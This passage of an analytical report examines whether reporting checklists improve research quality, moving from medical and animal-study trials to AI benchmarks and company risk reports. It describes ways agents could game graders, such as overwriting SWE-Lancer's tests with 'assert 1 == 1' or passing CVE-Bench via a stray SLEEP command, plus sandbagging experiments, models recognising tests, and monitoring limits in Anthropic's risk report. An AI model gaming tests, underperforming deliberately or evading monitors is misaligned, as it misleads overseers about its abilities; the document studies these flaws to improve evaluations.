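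The checklist may have had a small effect on other items too. Reporting rates were higher in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 subitems, lower for six and the same for three. In an exploratory analysis, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 29.1% in the ordinary group. Reporting of blinding hardly differed, at 19.2% and 18.8%. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on one subitem, because they thought a much smaller gain wouldn't justify the extra work for authors. The request also added about three days to the median time papers spent in the editorial office.

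Authors' failure to complete the checklist doesn't explain the result, because 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group came with a completed form, and these papers scored about the same as the whole group. Authors had to state on the form where each item appeared, yet their papers typically reported fewer than half of the items. Some authors may have admitted the gaps on the form and others may have claimed too much, but nobody at the journal checked the forms.

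### A compulsory checklist at the Nature journals

In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a checklist when they revised their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers submitted before and after the change. The researchers matched these with papers on similar topics that other publishers released around the same time, and removed dates and journal names before trained assessors read the papers.

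The main measure was whether a paper on live animals addressed four items: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. In the Nature journals, the number of papers that addressed all four rose from none of 203 before the change to 31 of 189 (16.4%) after it. (The abstract gives the second total as 181, but the results table gives 189, which fits the percentage.) In the other journals, the number was one of 164 before and one of 189 after.

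The researchers' target of 80% was very demanding. If the items were independent, a paper with a 95% chance of covering each one would cover all four only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Exclusions were the least reported item, covered by only 31% of the later Nature papers.

Hair and colleagues measured the same four items in IICARus and found all four in 1.5% of papers in the ordinary group and 0.9% in the checklist group. The Nature checklist was therefore associated with a much larger improvement. It probably helped that Nature's editors worked with authors to get the form completed, and that they asked for it when authors were already revising and had a good chance of publication.

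The Nature study wasn't randomised, however, so it can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the journals' other efforts to improve reporting. The lack of change in the matched journals makes a general trend an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. But in the quarterly results, reporting of most of the four items seemed to drift upwards in both sets of journals, so a small part of the gain might have come without the checklist.

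### Reminders, templates and expert checks

The 2019 scoping review lists 31 proposed ways to get authors to follow reporting guidelines. Researchers had evaluated 11 of them, and the review found only four randomised trials. The one clear success was COBWEB, a writing tool that breaks CONSORT into short points with examples. Students tested it under controlled conditions by writing sections of a paper from a published trial plan. WebCONSORT, which gave authors a customised list of items while they revised real papers, had no significant effect. In that trial, 39% of the manuscripts that the journals' editorial staff had classified as randomised trials were not randomised trials.

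Four more recent trials tested reminders, templates and expert checks. The table shows their results beside those of IICARus, all converted to percentage points.

| Trial | What the researchers added | Papers compared | Difference in share of items reported (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IICARus | Request for a completed checklist | 672 | +2.7 points between medians (no interval given) |
| CONSORT-PR | Email reminding peer reviewers of ten items | 243 | +2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
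| SPIRIT-PR | The same, for plans of trials | 178 | +0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| GRReaT | Writing template with checklist items built in | 37 | +6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4) |
| *BMJ Open* trial | Expert check of eight items, with specific requests to authors | 24 | +17.9 points (3.9 to 32.3) |

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports the two trials of reminders. When a reviewer agreed to assess a paper, the journal emailed them ten important items that authors often report badly and asked them to request any that were missing. The samples were large enough that a gain of more than about eight points is unlikely. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may not want another task, and that they may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Reviewers may also have requested the items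 and received poor answers, but the trials didn't measure this.

The template trial is much less informative. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, enrolled 130 authors who were starting to write up a health study, but could analyse only 37 finished manuscripts. The interval for the templates' effect includes both a small harm and a benefit as large as that of the expert check. All participants also knew that experts would review their manuscripts, which may have made the comparison group more careful than usual.

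Expert checking had the largest measured effect. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) took 24 reports of randomised trials under review at *BMJ Open* and assigned half to a check by a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well. The student used the authors' checklist to look for eight important items in the paper, then wrote requests for any that were missing. In one sample request, the student asked the authors to name who was blinded instead of only calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent the requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

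All 24 papers had come with a completed CONSORT checklist, so the trial measured the effect of checking the papers in addition to asking for a checklist. After adjustment for starting scores, the checked papers adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than the others (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine checked papers that were revised, six reached the full score and two others improved. In the comparison group, three of nine improved, mostly because ordinary reviewers had asked for the missing details.

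The result depends partly on how Blanco and colleagues scored six papers, three from each group, that had no revised version because the journal rejected them after review. They gave each paper eight minus its original score, so a paper that started with two items ended with six, because they considered rejecting a badly reported paper a kind of editorial success. This is an odd way to measure reporting, but it didn't create the effect, since the difference was larger without the six papers, at 1.75 items. The difference almost vanished, at 0.03 items, only under the assumption that the rejected comparison papers would all have reached full marks and the rejected checked papers wouldn't have improved at all.

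The trial was very small, with one checker at one journal. The requests covered only the eight items that the assessors later scored, so the trial can't show whether authors became more careful about anything else.

Other evidence on checking is mixed. A 2011 trial by Erik Cobo and colleagues added an expert review based on reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues count it as a strong improvement, while the 2019 scoping review describes its effect as slightly positive, smaller than expected and not significant. In a non-randomised study at an orthodontics journal, an editor returned papers to authors until the reporting was good enough, and 33 of 37 items reached perfect compliance.

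Together, the studies suggest that checking the paper improves reporting more than asking for a checklist, which has little effect. The evidence that asking for a checklist does little is much stronger than the evidence for how much checking helps.

Checking also takes more staff time. The *BMJ Open* check took an average of 87 minutes a paper. At the time of IICARus, *PLOS ONE* published roughly 5,000 live-animal papers a year. Checking eight items in each paper at that rate would take about 7,250 hours a year, the work of about four full-time staff. A large publisher could afford this, but it would need more staff to also check papers that it later rejected, or to check all 38 ARRIVE subitems.

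### Better reports of the same experiments

In most of these studies, a paper could score well on an item by admitting a weakness. The Nature assessors, for example, accepted a statement that the researchers had not used blinding just as they accepted a statement that they had. The table gives separate counts for papers that reported taking a precaution and for all papers that mentioned it, including those that reported not taking it. For randomisation, the middle columns count only papers that described the method.

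| Precaution (live-animal papers in Nature journals) | Reported taking it, before | Reported taking it, after | Mentioned it at all, before | Mentioned it at all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 1.8% | 11.2% | 10% | 68% |
| Blinding | 4.0% | 22.8% | 6% | 63% |
| Sample size calculation | 2.0% | 14.8% | 4% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from authors saying what they hadn't done. This lets readers treat an unblinded result with more caution, but it doesn't improve the experiment.

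Even the middle columns probably overstate any change in how scientists worked. Authors did not have to complete the checklist until they revised a paper, when most of the experiments were over. Some of the rise in reported blinding must have come from authors mentioning precautions they had already taken. A few authors may have learned of the policy early enough to plan for it, but the study covered only papers submitted in the first 18 months.

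Hair and colleagues cite evidence that animal studies tend to overestimate effects when they don't report measures against bias. The overestimates presumably come from not taking those measures, so fuller reporting alone wouldn't make results more accurate. Disclosing that a study wasn't blinded, for example, doesn't correct its results. A rule that makes careless authors write fuller reports could even make completeness a poorer guide to quality.

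A checklist would have to reach researchers earlier to change their experiments. Hair and colleagues mention the suggestion that submission is too late, and point to newer guidelines for planning animal research. In 2019, the scoping review found no evaluations of measures aimed at education, grant applications or research plans. SPIRIT-PR concerned research plans, but its researchers measured how completely authors described a trial, not whether the trial was run better.

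### What carries over to AI evaluations

Authors and reviewers in AI probably behave like those in medicine and biology. Some researchers answered "yes" to every question on AI conference checklists, much as some *PLOS ONE* authors completed forms for incomplete papers. Reviewers in AI are also short of time, so a conference that only reminds them to look for missing settings should expect a result like that of Speich and colleagues.

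Vague items will also cause problems in AI evaluation forms. In IICARus, pairs of assessors agreed very well on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis, such as a single animal or a whole cage. In the template trial, two reporting experts needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements. AI evaluators could take just as long to agree on whether a paper had adequately defined "reasoning". Hair and colleagues recommend shorter guidelines with items that assessors can agree on, which would suit AI evaluation forms too.

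Reports of AI evaluations should be easier to check than reports of medical or animal studies, because software can compare a paper with the settings stored in the evaluation harness. Medical journals can rarely make such a comparison. For example, no log file records whether a nurse knew which patients had received the drug. Outsiders can also rerun many AI evaluations, as the STAI-X conference did for some of its papers, whereas repeating an animal experiment takes new animals and often months of work.

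An evaluation cannot always be rerun, because a company may have withdrawn the model or a long agent test may cost too much to repeat. A rerun also reproduces any mistakes in the design. Someone who reran RedSage-Bench with the faulty stop instruction would get the same wrong score, just as a second unblinded animal experiment could repeat the bias of the first.

The most important difference between medicine and AI evaluation may be how easily researchers can fix the problems a checklist reveals. A medical researcher who realises at submission that nobody randomised the patients can only admit it, while an AI evaluator can often still correct the settings or the scoring and rerun the test. A checklist completed at submission could therefore improve how researchers run AI evaluations, which it rarely could in medicine, and we would learn almost nothing about the size of that effect from trials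 of medical checklists.

AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped in medicine. Researchers needed an editor's approval to publish in *BMJ Open*, whereas a company can post its benchmark scores on its own website. Blanco and colleagues could also choose eight items that reviewers of medical evidence already use to judge the risk of bias. AI researchers have less evidence about which omissions usually mislead readers, so a journal that copied the *BMJ Open* check might spend its 87 minutes requesting eight details that matter less than others.

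## Whether well-documented benchmarks are better benchmarks

The medical trials measured the effect of journals asking authors for fuller reports. Researchers can also score many benchmarks on documentation and quality and check whether the two are correlated. A correlation might arise only because careful teams do both well, but without one, readers would have little reason to treat good documentation as a sign of a good benchmark.

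### Scoring benchmarks on 46 criteria

For *BetterBench*, the 2024 project that produced a checklist for benchmark developers, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks. Sixteen test foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and eight test other systems, such as medical image classifiers. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its scores. (The abstract that Reuel and colleagues published in the conference proceedings mentions 40 practices and 25 benchmarks.)

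| Stage | Criteria | One example | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | The paper defines the ability under test | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 19 | The paper states the benchmark's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | The developers respond to users' reports of problems | 9.6 |

MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5. The paper doesn't identify the highest-scoring benchmark, but it contrasts MMLU with GPQA, which scored 11.0. The AI developer Anthropic reported results on both when it announced its Claude 3 models, without mentioning the difference in quality. MMLU was one of the most widely used tests of its time, so its weaknesses matter a great deal for the baseline quality of AI evaluations.

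Benchmarks with better design scores also tended to have better "usability" scores, which combine implementation, documentation and maintenance. Across 24 benchmarks, the correlation was 0.69 (95% confidence interval about 0.40 to 0.86), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the eight benchmarks that were not for foundation models, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant.

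The design and usability scores overlap in what they measure, so the correlation between them is weaker evidence than it may seem that documentation and substance go together. Authors can fully meet nine of the 14 design criteria just by writing something in the paper, such as a definition of the concept, a list of use cases or a reason for choosing the metric. The other five require further work, such as involving experts, measuring human performance or testing whether rewording a question changes the result. Two of the documentation criteria, passing peer review and testing for statistical significance, also take more than writing. Reuel and colleagues don't report how design correlates with documentation alone, which accounts for 19 of the 32 usability criteria.

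Their definition of quality adds to the overlap. They define a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable, so a well-explained benchmark is better almost by definition. They did not assess construct validity, which they say would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. A benchmark could therefore get full marks for defining "reasoning" even if its questions tested memory.

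BetterBench's online table can't yet show whether scoring benchmarks makes them better. It lists only the tested concept, the ratings, a year and some tags, with no earlier scores, so readers can't see whether any developer fixed a benchmark after a poor rating. The table could eventually show this if it kept earlier scores, because BetterBench says it will update the table over time, and Reuel and colleagues invite developers to submit new benchmarks or request a reassessment.

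### What 445 benchmark papers did about validity

*Measuring what Matters* reviews construct validity, which *BetterBench* set aside. A language model screened papers on language-model benchmarks found in the proceedings of six leading conferences, and 29 experts read the papers that remained. The final set contained 445 benchmarks.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they measured | 78.2% |
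| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly four in five papers included a definition, which takes a few sentences, but fewer than one in six used statistics to compare results. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

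The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain. Two people read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also counted practices but didn't rate each benchmark's overall validity, so it can't show whether benchmarks with clear definitions were better measures.

It does suggest that some reporting rules could improve quality with little extra work. Researchers can usually calculate a margin of error from results they already have, so a conference that required one could raise the 16% without asking anyone to redesign a benchmark. Poorly chosen questions are harder to fix. The review's example is benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not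 predict how it would do with larger numbers. Stating the source of every problem would not correct this weakness.

### Open benchmarks that were still wrong

Some benchmarks have had serious scoring faults even though their developers published the questions, the code and a detailed paper. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and applies it to ten popular ones. The checklist covers outcome validity, meaning that an agent passes only if it has completed the task; task validity, meaning that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test; and reporting. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity, and all ten with reporting.

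τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state. After a correct refusal the database is unchanged, but it is also unchanged if the agent does nothing. These tasks make up 38% of the airline section, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35%. Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate of performance. That overstates the error for real agents, some of which presumably earned those points by reading the rules and refusing.

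KernelBench asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Its harness gives the same random numbers to the model's kernel and a correct one, then compares the outputs. It varied the numbers but not the data's shape or memory layout, so a kernel that would fail on other layouts could pass.

In some tasks, such as computing mean(softmax(x)), the correct output doesn't depend on the input values. Softmax turns n numbers into n positive values that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that ignored the input values and returned 1/n would pass. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write harder tests, checked the tests by hand and ran them on kernels that another team had published. They found that the share of those kernels counted as correct had been 31 percentage points too high.

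SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file on a system that the agent could access. Even without the password, an agent could list the files and overwrite them. It could replace each test with "assert 1 == 1", which always passes, and score 100% without completing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but not that any published score depended on it.

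Documentation did not prevent these faults. The SWE-Lancer paper even discussed the risk that agents might game the grader. The KernelBench paper described the team's efforts to find flaws and estimated the flaws' effects. It earned all three of the checklist's marks for these items, though the assessors called the efforts insufficient. KernelBench still failed all three checks on its scoring.

But openness helped outsiders find the faults, which is the best counterargument. Zhu and colleagues could read the scoring code, run an agent that did nothing and retest other people's kernels. They assessed only open-source benchmarks, which ruled out FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark without open access. A closed benchmark with the same faults might have kept a better reputation because nobody outside could check it. Counting known faults is therefore a poor way to compare open and closed benchmarks.

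Publishing the code and data was more useful here than describing them. A very attentive reader might have suspected a fault from a prose account of τ-bench's scorer, but running an empty agent showed it clearly. The checklist's reporting items include the score of such a trivial agent, which τ-bench's developers hadn't reported. If a standard had required that score, they would probably have found the fault themselves.

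### Reporting and soundness in the same ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues published a mark for every checklist item, so readers can compare reporting with soundness directly. The table gives the number of items each benchmark met.

| Benchmark | Reporting (of 13) | Outcome validity | Task validity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 12 | 1 of 1 | 9 |
| Cybench | 9 | 2 of 2 | 10 |
| GAIA | 7 | 2 of 2 | 6 |
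| SWE-Lancer | 7 | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| KernelBench | 7 | 0 of 3 | 8 |
| OSWorld | 6 | 2 of 3 | 8 |
| τ-bench | 6 | 4 of 8 | 10 |
| BIRD | 6 | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| WebArena | 6 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 1 of 2 | 10 |

The two benchmarks with the best reporting were also among the soundest. Across all ten, reporting quality has a correlation of about 0.54 with the share of outcome checks met and 0.18 with the share of task checks met. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which would require a value above about 0.63 with ten benchmarks. The first drops to 0.37 without MLE-bench, which had only one applicable outcome check. Some other benchmarks also had very few.

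These figures are consistent with either a moderate link between good reporting and sound scoring or no link. But they show that good reporting doesn't reliably indicate sound scoring in any single benchmark. GAIA, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench all met seven reporting items, but one passed all its outcome checks, one passed half and one passed none.

The same paper describes how a checklist led to repairs in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in websites. Zhu also led the team that built CVE-Bench. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause with a SLEEP command and uses the delay to infer what the database contains. The scorer checked only for a SLEEP command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This flaw had inflated performance by 32.5%.

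The team found a second fault while answering a checklist item that requires an automatic solver to show that each task is set up correctly. During trial runs, agents kept passing one type of attack, and the team discovered that the agents could reach the target server directly without attacking the website. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. This supports the idea that forms improve quality by making authors reflect, at least when filling in the form requires them to run a test. But this is only one benchmark, and the people who repaired it also wrote the checklist.

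### Whether openness keeps a benchmark useful

A benchmark may also be better if it remains useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and asked which had become saturated and no longer separated the best models reliably. They compared the top score, s₁, with the fifth-highest, s₅, on a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

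saturation = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by a measure of the uncertainty in that gap. A saturation value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 90% on a test of 200 questions, R is about 0.51 and saturation is 0.77, which counts as high. With the same scores on a test of 10,000 questions, R is about 1.35 and saturation is 0.16.

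By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The most consistent predictors were age and the number of questions, with older benchmarks and smaller ones more saturated. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because the same gap counts for more on a larger test, as the example shows. The effect of age was modest, and the simple trend wasn't statistically significant.

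Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test questions doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, which suggests that design matters. However, the researchers warn that the effect of age is hard to separate from that of the construction method.

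The study can't show whether documentation helps, because it included only benchmarks with public documentation and a clear evaluation protocol. Saturation also isn't always a sign of poor quality, since a sound test becomes saturated when models master what it measures. A badly scored test might still separate models for years by measuring the wrong thing.

### Which flaws a good document could prevent

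*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and groups the criticisms under nine headings. Documentation is part of only one heading, but it could affect several others. The table sorts some of the flaws described in the paper by how much good documentation could help.

| Flaw | What a good document could do |
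|---|---|
| Nobody defined the concept under test | Prevent it, if the form asks for a definition before the authors write the questions |
| Outsiders lack the code or settings to repeat a test | Prevent it, if the standard requires both |
| All the questions are in English | Reveal it |
| Exam questions stand in for professional work | Reveal it |
| The test questions may be in a model's training data | Partly reveal it, by dating the questions |
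| A hidden cue gives away the answers | Nothing, if the authors haven't noticed the cue |
| A model deliberately underperforms | Nothing |
| Everyone uses a poor benchmark because everyone else does | Very little |

Missing definitions are a problem. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that found four fairness benchmarks for language models did not define contested terms such as "stereotype". A documentation form with a field for definitions would at least have made the developers choose them.

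Detecting contamination requires information from both benchmark creators and model developers. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had posted before 5 September 2021, but none of those posted later. A benchmark record with the date of each question would let outsiders look for such a pattern. But they also need to know what was in the model's training data, and an October 2024 study found that only nine of 30 models came with a report of overlap between training and test data.

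Hidden cues are much harder to document. One model seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. An accurate datasheet would have described the images' source and labels without mentioning the drains, because nobody had realised they mattered. Access to the images helped the researchers more than a longer description would have.

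Benchmark authors also cannot control sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Eriksson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. Even a sound, fully documented benchmark would produce a misleading score in such a case.

A document written at release can't anticipate later changes either. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, relied on live websites. Thirteen of its 46 Chrome tasks stopped working when those sites changed, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Thirteen out of 46 is 28%, so the estimate assumes that the agent would have solved every broken task, and the true loss may have been smaller. Rereading the original paper would not have revealed the broken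 tasks, so the developers would have had to rerun the tasks regularly to find them.

### Scoring quality directly

If descriptions are a weak guide to quality, a standard could try to measure quality itself. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) proposes DataRubrics, a system that would use automated quality metrics to hold dataset creators accountable. A quality score would help a reader choose between two datasets more than a completed form would, and software could score far more datasets than experts could read. The system would still need validation, because a program that grades what authors write about their data could reward good writing, much as the NeurIPS checklist assistant did.

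Any published score can also become a target. Eriksson and colleagues link the gaming of benchmarks to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The same could happen to scores for the benchmarks themselves. On the *BetterBench* scale, a team could earn 15 points on each of the nine design criteria that need only writing. The scale also gives five points for mentioning an issue without addressing it, so the team could collect those on the other five. Its design score would be:

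(9 × 15 + 5 × 5) / 14 ≈ 11.4

That is above both the 10 points that count as reasonably good and the average of the 24 benchmarks, and the team would have reached it without changing any questions.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the assessment by concentrating on easy criteria, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met no criteria. This is fair for items such as a working script or a contact person, which help users whatever the developer's motive. The argument is less convincing for written explanations, which can make a poor test look rigorous. In their rules, Reuel and colleagues ask developers not to game the assessment, for example by updating the date of a code check without checking the code, but they describe no way to enforce this.

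Measures of benchmark quality based on how models perform would be harder to improve by rewriting a paper. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't simply follow those of tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. Comparing such results with documentation scores for the same benchmarks would test whether well-documented benchmarks are better much more directly than comparing one part of a checklist with another.

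These measures can expose problems that no single benchmark's documentation would show. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as an improvement in safety. To detect this, researchers need scores from many models on many tests and enough detail about each run to tell whether the scores are comparable.

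## Company evaluation reports under public and legal scrutiny

The companies that build AI models hold many of the run details needed to tell whether two scores are comparable. They usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, with each major release, and some now also publish risk reports on the harm their models could do. Companies can lose sales by publishing unflattering results in these reports, but publishing false results can be illegal.

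### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover how the developer built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it.

| Edition | Developers | Source of the information | Mean score | Range |
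|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents, with a chance for developers to object | 37 | 12 to 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that developers prepared for the index | 58 | 33 to 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Developers' reports, or the scorers' own search if a company sent none | 40 | 14 to 95 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 came largely from the change in method. Developers used the process to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the mean without them would have been about 41, four points above 2023. This is decent evidence that companies will publish more when someone sends them a specific list and announces the scores, although companies that expected to do badly could decline to take part.

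The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers revised the indicators, adding some on data acquisition and monitoring, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Separating a real decline from a tougher test would require scoring the companies that appear in both editions on only the indicators that didn't change.

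The index measures how much a company discloses, not the quality of what it discloses. A developer can earn a point for describing poor safety evaluations and lose one for not disclosing an excellent evaluation. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 therefore shows that IBM was unusually open, but it is weak evidence of how well IBM tests its models.

STREAM is a narrower standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts and started with tests of chemical and biological knowledge in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under STREAM, developers should explain how each test relates to a threat, how they wrote and graded the questions, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model and people performed on the same questions, and how the results led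 to the company's conclusion. The paper includes examples of good answers and a three-page template.

The last item is rare in the general-purpose forms. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 62% on a virology test and concludes that the risk is acceptable. A reader needs to know what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, and whether the company chose that threshold before it saw the result. If experts average 40% on the same questions, the 62% looks alarming, and the company must have relied on some other evidence. A report that followed STREAM would disclose that evidence.

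### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover the largest developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
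| Main report on a new model | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Goes on the company's website |
| What the public sees | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | For the larger companies, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Standard for evaluations | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | No set criteria; larger companies describe their own approach |
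| Grounds for withholding from the public | Protecting safety measures and commercial secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The three criteria come from the Code's Appendix 3. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting tested and free of methodological faults. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. The RedSage-Bench run that stopped at the first line break would meet the third criterion, reproducibility, but not internal validity. The Code is one of the few sets of reporting rules that explicitly require sound evaluations as well as complete reports.

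However, the public can't easily see whether companies meet the criteria, because the full report goes to the regulator. The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

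SB 53 gives the public more direct access to reports but has fewer rules about their quality. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban may encourage vague claims, since a prosecutor could much more easily disprove "our monitors catch 95% of attempts" than "we have robust monitoring".

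### Whether reports changed

Good before-and-after evidence on these laws is scarce. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful case because the series began before SB 53 took effect. In October 2025 the company released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Bowman and colleagues described the report as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own safety policy. Fuller reports followed in February and August 2026. The law may have encouraged them, but Anthropic had evidently planned something similar anyway.

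SB 53 also led Anthropic to write a separate, thinner "frontier compliance framework" alongside its existing policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If other companies do the same, the law could set a minimum for reporting while the best reports remain voluntary, and companies could stop writing them.

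The evidence is clearer that a critical reader can get a report changed. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR then wrote a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

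METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because, by the time of its review, it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

Researchers might be able to measure SB 53's effect by scoring reports from 2025 and 2026 on one fixed checklist and comparing companies above the law's $500 million revenue threshold with those below it. Few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so even a large effect might be hard to distinguish from the habits of two or three companies.

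### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. Its argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then argues that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The remaining claims concern narrower kinds of misalignment, deliberate tampering and whether the company has considered the right threats.

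Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, reports evaluations of the monitors and lists important limitations. This documentation is exceptionally full by the standards of the audits of benchmark papers and model cards.

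In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

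The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version, which included examples that the company had removed from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public appendix could have made the monitoring seem stronger than it was even if every sentence was accurate. A description of a monitoring system covers what it is meant to catch, and a test on planted cases measures how often it catches those cases, but real examples can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

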